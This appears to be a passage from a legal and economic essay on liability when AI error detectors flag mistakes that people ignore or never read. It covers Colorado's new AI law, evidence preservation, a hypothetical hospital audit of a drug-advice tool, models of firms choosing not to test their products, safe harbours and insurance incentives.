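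The penalty in federal court depends on why the score disappeared. If the vendor failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it and the loss harmed the patient's case, the judge can order measures to repair the harm, such as letting the patient present evidence about the deletion. To tell the jury to assume that the log was unfavourable to the vendor, the judge must first find that the vendor intended to keep it from the patient. This test is stricter than the EU's, under which failing to disclose evidence is enough for a court to presume the product defective, whatever the motive. State courts have their own rules.

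The federal rule does not apply if the parties can restore or replace the lost information. Rerunning the detector may recover the score, but it can't show whether the doctor saw a flag, or who dismissed it and when. Records of those events are harder to replace than the score and matter more to a claim about an ignored warning.

In the copyright suits against OpenAI, a magistrate judge in New York ordered the company in May 2025 to preserve ChatGPT outputs it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had asked it to delete. OpenAI's duty to keep saving new conversations ended that September. The judge later ordered it to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a more senior judge upheld that order in January 2026. Those cases concern copying, but a claimant seeking evidence about ignored flags could cite them if a company said it could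 not produce logs on a large scale.

England's business courts go further in requiring a party to disclose documents that it knows damage its own case, even if the other side hasn't asked for them. A vendor whose managers had read a report on ignored flags would have to disclose that report there.

### Notices and records in Colorado

In May 2026, Colorado replaced its AI Act with *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about jobs, housing, credit, education and similar matters. A lawsuit by xAI could delay it (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026), but *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave the January date on 20 November.

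A deployer must tell people that it uses such a system. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the decision and the system's role in plain language. The person can then ask for a human review, which the deployer must provide if commercially reasonable. The reviewer must not simply default to the system's output and must have enough information to understand its "material limitations". A flag marking that output as doubtful seems to count as such information, although the act doesn't mention error detectors.

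The act's best provision on suppressed warnings requires developers to tell deployers, within a reasonable time, about changes to a system's "risk mitigation" and about updates, including to default settings, that are likely to materially affect its performance. A developer that turned off the error detector in a hiring tool would probably have to tell the employers using it. Slightly raising the detector's threshold might be too small a change to require disclosure.

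Developers and deployers must keep records that show compliance for at least three years. The act suggests keeping version numbers, change logs and records of important changes to reduce risk, but does not expressly require records of individual scores or overrides.

The act has large gaps. It largely exempts hospitals and other healthcare providers in Colorado, except for employment decisions, and it exempts medical devices that the FDA oversees. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the notice and record duties. Until 2030, companies generally get 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue, unless they acted knowingly or repeatedly. A rejected applicant can still sue under other laws, including anti-discrimination law, where courts will divide fault between developers and deployers.

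The state has been drafting more detailed rules. The August version of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would make a landlord disclose a tenant's risk score if the score led to a higher deposit. In its example, the tenant scores 82 out of 100 for likely property damage. Because this score measures the tenant's risk rather than the chance that the system is wrong, the landlord could disclose it without disclosing any internal warning about the system.

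A separate Colorado law on chatbots comes closer to requiring an audit. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, operators must report every year to the attorney general, who can require figures on how well their detection and response procedures work. Such figures could include a risk classifier's recall. The August draft defines an "alert" as an instance in which the operator "becomes aware" of a possible violation, through a complaint or its own detection. An operator might argue that a risk score that no one had read did not make it aware of a possible violation.

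The state had published a revised draft but no final rules by the public hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the state has not estimated the cost of compliance, and asks for at least 12 months between the final rules and the start of the duties. The complaint about the timetable is fair, since companies might otherwise have only weeks to prepare.

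### What an audit of ignored warnings would measure

A log does little good if nobody analyses it. In a hypothetical example, a hospital audits three months of logs from its drug-advice tool, which gave 20,000 answers in that time.

| Measure | The hospital's result | Does a rule demand it? |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 1,200 of 20,000 answers (6%) | No, though the AI Act's logs may make it possible to calculate |
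| Recall on sampled cases | About 56% | No, but Colorado could demand similar figures from chatbot operators |
| Share of flags reviewed | 900 of 1,200 (75%) | No general rule; American auditing standards require follow-up of items that auditors select for investigation |
| Override rate and reasons | 630 of 900 (70%), with reasons for 400 | No; American bank guidance covered overrides until April 2026 |
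| Threshold changes and their authors | Two changes, one with no recorded author | Colorado will require notice of some changes, but not the author's name |
| Outcomes after overrides | 12 wrong answers in a sample of 100 | Only for serious harm, mainly under medical device rules |

No current rule requires a hospital to measure all six. The full list is a proposal, and a hospital could adopt it without waiting for a regulator.

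To estimate recall, pharmacists check a random 200 of the flagged answers and find 40 wrong, which suggests about 240 errors among all 1,200. They also check 1,000 of the 18,800 unflagged answers and find 10 wrong, which suggests another 188. The estimated recall is 240 out of 428, or 56%. Because the estimate for unflagged answers is based on only ten errors, the true recall could easily be from about 41% to 73%.

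As with the older drug alerts, the sample of overrides is more useful than the override rate. If 12% of the 630 overridden flags were correct, doctors accepted about 76 wrong answers after seeing a warning. If the 300 unread flags were as accurate as flags in general, about 60 of them were also correct.

The detector missed 188 wrong answers, more than the roughly 136 that got through because staff ignored or never read a flag. A hospital that looked only at its override rate might have retrained its doctors when it needed a better detector. The audit should also record what happened to the patients, because one missed interaction can matter more than 50 harmless mistakes about when to take a vitamin.

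The record of each threshold change should include the date, the old and new settings, who approved the change, the reason, and any tests used to support it. Such records were important evidence in the U.S. Bank case. Somebody outside the team that runs the tool should choose the audit samples, since that team has an interest in a good result.

### Privacy, cost and trade secrets

Privacy is the most serious objection to keeping more logs. A record of the verapamil conversation contains health information, and a record of overrides lets managers monitor individual doctors. Under EU data protection law, organisations should not keep personal data longer than they need it. The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations also showed that a lawsuit may prevent a company from deleting data as it promised.

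A hospital can reduce the problem by storing the scores separately from the conversations. For most answers, it could keep a code number, the time, the model version, the threshold, the score, and what the doctor did with any flag. But a score alone doesn't show whether an answer was wrong, so the hospital would also need the text of the answers it samples and of any that led to a complaint. It could restrict access to that text and delete the text of other answers sooner. Some risk would remain, because a code number that staff can link back to a patient is still personal data.

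Storage cost is a weak objection to requiring deployers to keep scores. If each record takes 200 bytes, a service that gives a million answers a day would produce about 73 gigabytes a year. At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month, keeping those records for a year would cost less than $20. For a model the size of Llama-3.3-70B, one layer's activations for the same number of answers, at 500 tokens each, would come to about 3 million gigabytes a year and cost roughly $700,000 to keep for a year. A rule should therefore require the scores and not the activations.

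Human checking costs more than storing scores. The hospital's audit involved 1,300 checks, which would cost $26,000 a quarter at $20 each. That may be reasonable for drug advice and excessive for a tool that drafts appointment reminders, so the sample size should depend on the possible harm.

Developers also say that logs would reveal trade secrets. A list of scores and overrides reveals much less than the detector's weights or training data, though someone who knew a risk classifier's exact threshold might learn how to stay below it. Courts can deal with this by limiting who sees the log. The EU directive lets judges restrict access to documents and hearings, and American judges can issue protective orders. Colorado lets developers and deployers withhold trade secrets, but they must say so when they do. None of these rules justifies refusing a court all access to the log.

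## Does liability for ignored warnings reward companies for not looking?

Liability for ignored warnings rewards companies for not looking if courts consider only what a company actually knew. The reward disappears if a company must also pay for harm it could reasonably have discovered, as long as claimants can prove their case and the company can afford to pay.

A cautious lawyer might tell an AI vendor to leave its error detector off. A log full of flagged errors would help a claimant prove carelessness, and a memo about them could support punitive damages. Ramakrishnan describes the same incentive among AI developers, and adds that bad test results can drive customers away even if nobody sues. The incentive is particularly worrying in AI because developers have most of the expertise needed to discover the dangers.

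Good records can also protect a company. Och (2026), in *Negligence & AI*, writes that audit trails and records of human review can help settle a dispute about causation before it becomes expensive. But Och warns that claimants may treat an ambitious internal AI policy as a duty the company set for itself and then broke. A company therefore has a reason to keep records if it expects good results and to avoid keeping them if it suspects its tool is dangerous.

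### When ignorance is cheaper

Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) analyses how different liability rules affect a company's decision to investigate a danger. Three rules matter most here. Under strict liability, a company is liable for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Under knowledge-only negligence, it is liable if it failed to take reasonable care given what it knew. Under negligence with a duty to look, failing to investigate can also count as careless.

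Suppose a vendor thinks there is a 20% chance that its drug-advice tool has a serious fault, which would cause $1 million of injuries. The vendor can find out for $20,000 by running a detector over old answers and having pharmacists check the ones it flags. Repairing the fault would cost $300,000 and prevent all the injuries.

Testing the tool, and repairing it if necessary, costs $80,000 on average ($20,000 for the test plus 20% of the $300,000 repair). Not testing leads to an average of $200,000 in injuries, so the vendor ought to test. But repairing the tool without testing it would cost $300,000, which is more than the $200,000 it would save on average. A vendor that knows only that there is a 20% chance the tool needs repair is therefore not careless if it doesn't repair the tool.

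| Rule | Vendor's average cost if it tests | Vendor's average cost if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $80,000 | $200,000 |
| Knowledge-only negligence | $80,000 | $0 |
| Negligence with a duty to look | $80,000 | $200,000 |

Ignorance is cheaper only under a negligence rule that holds companies liable solely for problems they knew about. Making the test free would not change this, because the vendor would still expect to spend $60,000 on repairs if it tested. Cheap detectors alone therefore don't solve the problem. U.S. Bank, for example, stopped testing its discarded alerts mainly because of what the tests kept finding.

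Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, restate Shavell's rules and give the general condition under which a company is better off uninformed. If risk aversion is ignored, this happens under knowledge-only negligence when informed companies would spend more on precautions, on average, than uninformed ones. In the example, informed vendors spend an average of $60,000 on repairs and uninformed ones spend nothing.

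The result reverses if the vendor has stronger grounds for suspicion. If complaints raise the chance of a fault to 40%, expected injuries are $400,000, and even a vendor that has not tested would have to pay $300,000 for the repair. Testing first would cut its average cost to $140,000, because it could skip the repair if the tool turned out to be sound.

Ordinary negligence law includes a duty to look, because it is usually enough that a company should have known of the risk (constructive knowledge). But a claimant has to prove both that a reasonable vendor would have run the test and what the test would have found. If claimants could prove this less than 40% of the time, not testing would cost the vendor less than $80,000 and would again be the cheaper choice. A half-finished investigation might supply the missing proof, which gives the vendor a reason not to start one.

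A duty to look can also require too much testing. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued in 1992 that negligence can make companies spend too much on information, because a company that learns the required standard and meets it avoids paying for any harm that still occurs. A court should therefore ask whether a particular test was worth its cost rather than assume that every available test was.

### Untested chemicals

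The chemical industry is the best-known historical example. *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), by the law professor Wendy Wagner, argued that American courts gave manufacturers a reason not to study the long-term effects of their products. Someone with cancer had to prove that a chemical could cause the disease. The claim usually failed if nobody had tested the chemical, so a manufacturer that paid for a study might produce the evidence needed to win a case against it.

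Many chemicals did go untested. In 1998 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that 43% of the chemicals sold in the largest quantities had no publicly available basic toxicity data, and only 7% had a full set. Companies had reasons besides lawsuits to skip testing. It was expensive, and the law at the time made it hard for the EPA to require, so these figures don't measure how much liability contributed.

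Wagner proposed requiring manufacturers that skipped basic tests to prove that their product did not cause the harm. Similarly, if an AI vendor never tested its tool on drug interactions, a court could presume that a test would have revealed the fault.

The comparison between chemicals and AI is imperfect. A patient can often prove that an AI answer about a drug was wrong by checking it against the drug's label, without the vendor's help, so the vendor's flags would mainly help prove carelessness. The comparison is closer for claims that months of conversation with a chatbot worsened someone's mental illness, because the transcripts alone don't show what caused the decline.

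### When the doctor can check and the developer can improve the tool

Shavell analyzes a case in which one party can investigate. With medical AI, the developer can make the tool more accurate and the doctor can check its answers. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) built an economic model of this situation in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*.

In the model, a developer decides how much to invest in accuracy, and a doctor cannot see the amount. The AI recommends for or against a risky treatment. Its recommendation is right if the AI is reliable, but no better than a coin toss if it hallucinates. The doctor can pay for a check that catches some hallucinations and, unlike any real detector, never raises a false alarm. A bad outcome also damages the doctor's reputation.

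De Chiara and colleagues compared three rules. These are the main results for treatments so risky that the doctor would not choose them without the AI's support:

| Who pays for the harm | Effect on the doctor | Effect on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor | Checks when it is worthwhile | Makes no extra investment in accuracy |
| The developer, if the doctor followed the AI | Often checks too little, and never checks if reputation matters little | Invests if it expects the doctor to use the tool, though less than would be ideal |
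| The developer, but only if the doctor checked | Checks too much | Invests only if it expects the doctor to check |

When the doctor is liable, the developer doesn't invest in improvements because customers can't see them and won't pay more for them. If customers could see them, making the doctor liable would give both parties the right incentives. This is a good reason to publish reliable test results.

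Because customers usually can't see how accurate the tool is, the best liability rule depends on its accuracy. Making the doctor liable can be better than making the developer liable, but only while the tool is moderately accurate and the doctor's checks are worth their cost. Once the tool is accurate enough that checking adds little, the developer should be liable, because liability gives it a reason to keep improving the tool.

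Better checking can also make the tool worse, because a hospital with a good detector could weaken the developer's incentive to fix the model. In the paper's numerical illustration, the doctor's check catches 80% of hallucinations, so a liable developer gains 80% less from each improvement in accuracy.

The result most relevant to ignored flags is about a rule that protects doctors who prove they checked the AI's recommendation, whatever they found. Under this rule, a doctor who cares little about reputation may discover a hallucination and follow the recommendation anyway, because the check has already moved the liability to the developer. A rule that rewards monitoring should therefore require a record of what the check found.

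Even if the result can be proved, the same rule can encourage doctors to pay for useless checks. Suppose a doctor will give a treatment whatever the check finds, and there is a 5% chance of a $100,000 injury. The doctor's expected liability is $5,000. A $500 check that catches 60% of hallucinations would move $2,000 of that liability to the developer, because it gives no warning in the other 40% of cases. A check that catches 95% would move only $250, so at the same price the doctor would be better off buying the less reliable one.

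The model leaves out the risk that a company's own records will be used against it. It helps decide who should pay, but not how to stop that party from avoiding evidence.

### Raising the cost of not looking

The most direct remedy is a duty to install available detectors. But a company could comply by installing a poor detector or setting its threshold so high that it rarely flagged anything. The duty should therefore also include testing the detector on the company's own kind of work.

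Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators consider extra penalties for a developer that causes a catastrophe after omitting a precaution that a comparable developer used. This would spare courts from deciding in the abstract which precautions are practical. It might also give developers a reason to discourage one another from adopting new safeguards, since the first to adopt one would raise the standard for the rest.

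Strict liability removes the advantage of ignorance in the vendor example, but only if the vendor can pay the damages in full. A vendor with assets of $350,000 cannot lose more than that, so not testing would cost it $70,000 on average. Testing would cost $80,000, so the vendor would be better off not testing.

Ramakrishnan gives two other reasons why strict liability only partly solves the problem. Evidence that a company knew of a danger can still lead to punitive damages, so the company still has a reason not to look. A company can also avoid liability by making it hard to prove that its model caused the harm. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can log how people use it, but if it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), anyone can run a copy without leaving such a log. Under strict liability, a developer might publish the weights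 even though this is more dangerous, because victims would struggle to trace the harm. Under a negligence rule, a court could at least treat that choice as careless.

Mandatory reporting would give customers and regulators the information they need, but it can discourage companies from collecting that information. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) shows that companies may investigate more if they can keep bad results to themselves. This holds when companies are not liable at all or are liable only for negligence. Under strict liability the disclosure rule makes no difference, since the company pays for the harm anyway.

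A duty to report therefore needs a duty to look, which American law on child abuse material does not impose. Ramakrishnan proposes that developers pay extra damages if they fail to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm they cause, or if they do not hire independent investigators. Developers would owe these damages only after somebody had sued and won, so the penalties would do little about harms that nobody traces to the developer. Ramakrishnan doubts they would be enough and wants regulators or independent experts to make sure developers investigate before anyone is hurt.

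### Making it safer to look

A safe harbour protects a company that monitors its product and acts on what it finds. The EPA has long had one for environmental violations. A company that discovers a violation through a systematic audit, reports it promptly and corrects it can avoid the punitive part of the fine. The agency can still take away any money the company saved by breaking the rules.

A Texas AI law that took effect in January 2026 can give a company a defence if, for example, it discovers its own violation through testing. But only the state's attorney general enforces that law, so the defence does not help a company when a patient sues it for negligence.

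If a safe harbour protected companies from paying compensation, victims would bear the cost of errors that a company found too late. Protection from punitive damages would be easier to justify. But it would not make the vendor in the earlier example run its test under knowledge-only negligence, because the test would still cost $80,000 and the vendor would still owe nothing if it didn't test. A safe harbour works best alongside a duty to look. It should also require evidence that the company acted on its findings, or companies will run checks only to gain protection.

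Some companies would like a legal privilege for self-criticism that keeps their internal safety reviews out of court. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal court in Washington, D.C. protected the minutes of hospital staff meetings about patient care because it thought doctors would not criticise one another candidly if their comments could be used in a lawsuit. Few courts have extended this protection. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court refused to protect a shipping company's routine safety reviews, partly because companies already have good reasons to carry them out.

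In 2005, Congress created a narrower privilege for healthcare that covers safety reports hospitals prepare for patient safety organisations, but not the original medical records. It could protect a hospital's analysis of why its doctors ignored flags, but not a flag in a patient's record. This is sensible because the hospital can discuss its mistakes frankly and the patient can still find out what happened. A privilege that also covered the flags could deprive the patient of the only evidence that anyone was warned.

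Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence restricts how an injured person can use a company's later safety improvements as evidence against it. Suppose a tool gives a patient harmful advice in March and the vendor turns on its detector in April. The patient cannot use the April change to prove that the vendor was negligent in March, that the tool was defective or that it needed a warning. The patient can use the change to show that a detector was feasible, but only if the vendor disputes this.

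The protection has large gaps for AI vendors. It does not cover a detector that the vendor turned on in February, before the injury. Courts also often distinguish an improvement from the investigation that led to it. If the vendor ran its new detector over old answers and found 300 similar errors, the patient could probably use those results as evidence. State rules vary, and California allows evidence of later improvements in strict product liability cases. A vendor can therefore have some confidence in turning on a detector after an accident, but may hesitate to check how many earlier errors it missed.

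### The opposite danger: obeying bad flags

Heavy liability for overriding alerts could make professionals follow alerts they believe are wrong. Suppose an alert tells a doctor not to give a drug, and it is right 10% of the time. Giving the drug when the alert is right causes $10,000 of harm, while withholding it when the alert is wrong causes $2,000. Over 100 alerts, overriding them all would cause $100,000 of harm to patients and obeying them all would cause $180,000. But a doctor who expected to be sued only for wrongly overriding an alert would still obey every one.

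A patient can in principle also sue a doctor who carelessly withholds a useful drug, but may never learn that the drug would have helped. A patient harmed after a doctor overrides an alert can point to that alert. The mock jurors blamed radiologists more when an AI had detected the disease, which suggests that doctors have reason to worry that an alert will be used against them.

Evidence from ordinary medicine supports the concern. In 1996 the economists Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan studied older Americans treated for serious heart disease. In states that had directly limited malpractice liability, hospital spending fell by 5% to 9% with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. This suggests that fear of lawsuits can lead doctors to provide care of little value, though estimates for healthcare as a whole have been much smaller and none of this research concerned AI.

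Vendors could respond to liability by warning customers too often. In the earlier law-firm example, the extra flags from a lower threshold cost more to check than they saved. A vendor liable for errors it had not flagged would still have an incentive to lower the threshold, because the law firm would pay for the checks. Courts can discourage this by asking whether the vendor chose a sensible threshold, and by giving a vendor little credit for a warning it attached to nearly everything.

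### Insurance

Shavell's analysis assumes that companies care only about their average costs. Bajtelsmit and Thistle consider companies that also dislike uncertainty and can buy insurance. A company that investigates may learn that its activity is dangerous and then face a higher premium and more expensive precautions, while one that doesn't investigate can buy cover at the average price. Insurance can therefore make ignorance attractive even under strict liability, which would otherwise encourage companies to investigate.

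They also describe an insurance policy that would correct this. Every company pays the same premium, and the insurer refunds the extra cost of precautions to any company that finds and deals with a danger. In the vendor example, the premium would be $60,000, and a vendor that found and repaired the fault would get its $300,000 back. The vendor would pay $80,000 in total, including the test, whatever the test revealed.

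The insurer would have to verify that the vendor had run the test and made the repair. Bajtelsmit and Thistle assume it can do this perfectly, but in practice it would need access to the vendor's logs and some technical expertise.

Insurers have begun to treat AI as a separate risk. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American policies, has offered insurers optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability cover. A company whose policy has such an exclusion has more reason to find its own errors, because it will have to pay for them itself. But if the company runs out of money, a victim may get nothing.

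Specialist cover could do more to encourage monitoring. In 2025 Armilla, a company that assesses and insures AI systems, launched a policy backed by Lloyd's of London underwriters that covers losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. To price that cover sensibly, an insurer must first measure how well the tool performs. Companies that read their flags do not necessarily pay less, though, and there is little public evidence of such discounts.

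An insurer could ask a company for its detector's recall on the company's own work and the share of flags that staff review. Companies would then have a commercial reason to collect both figures. They would also have a reason to report them honestly, because an insurer may be able to refuse a claim from a company that falsely said it reviewed every flag.
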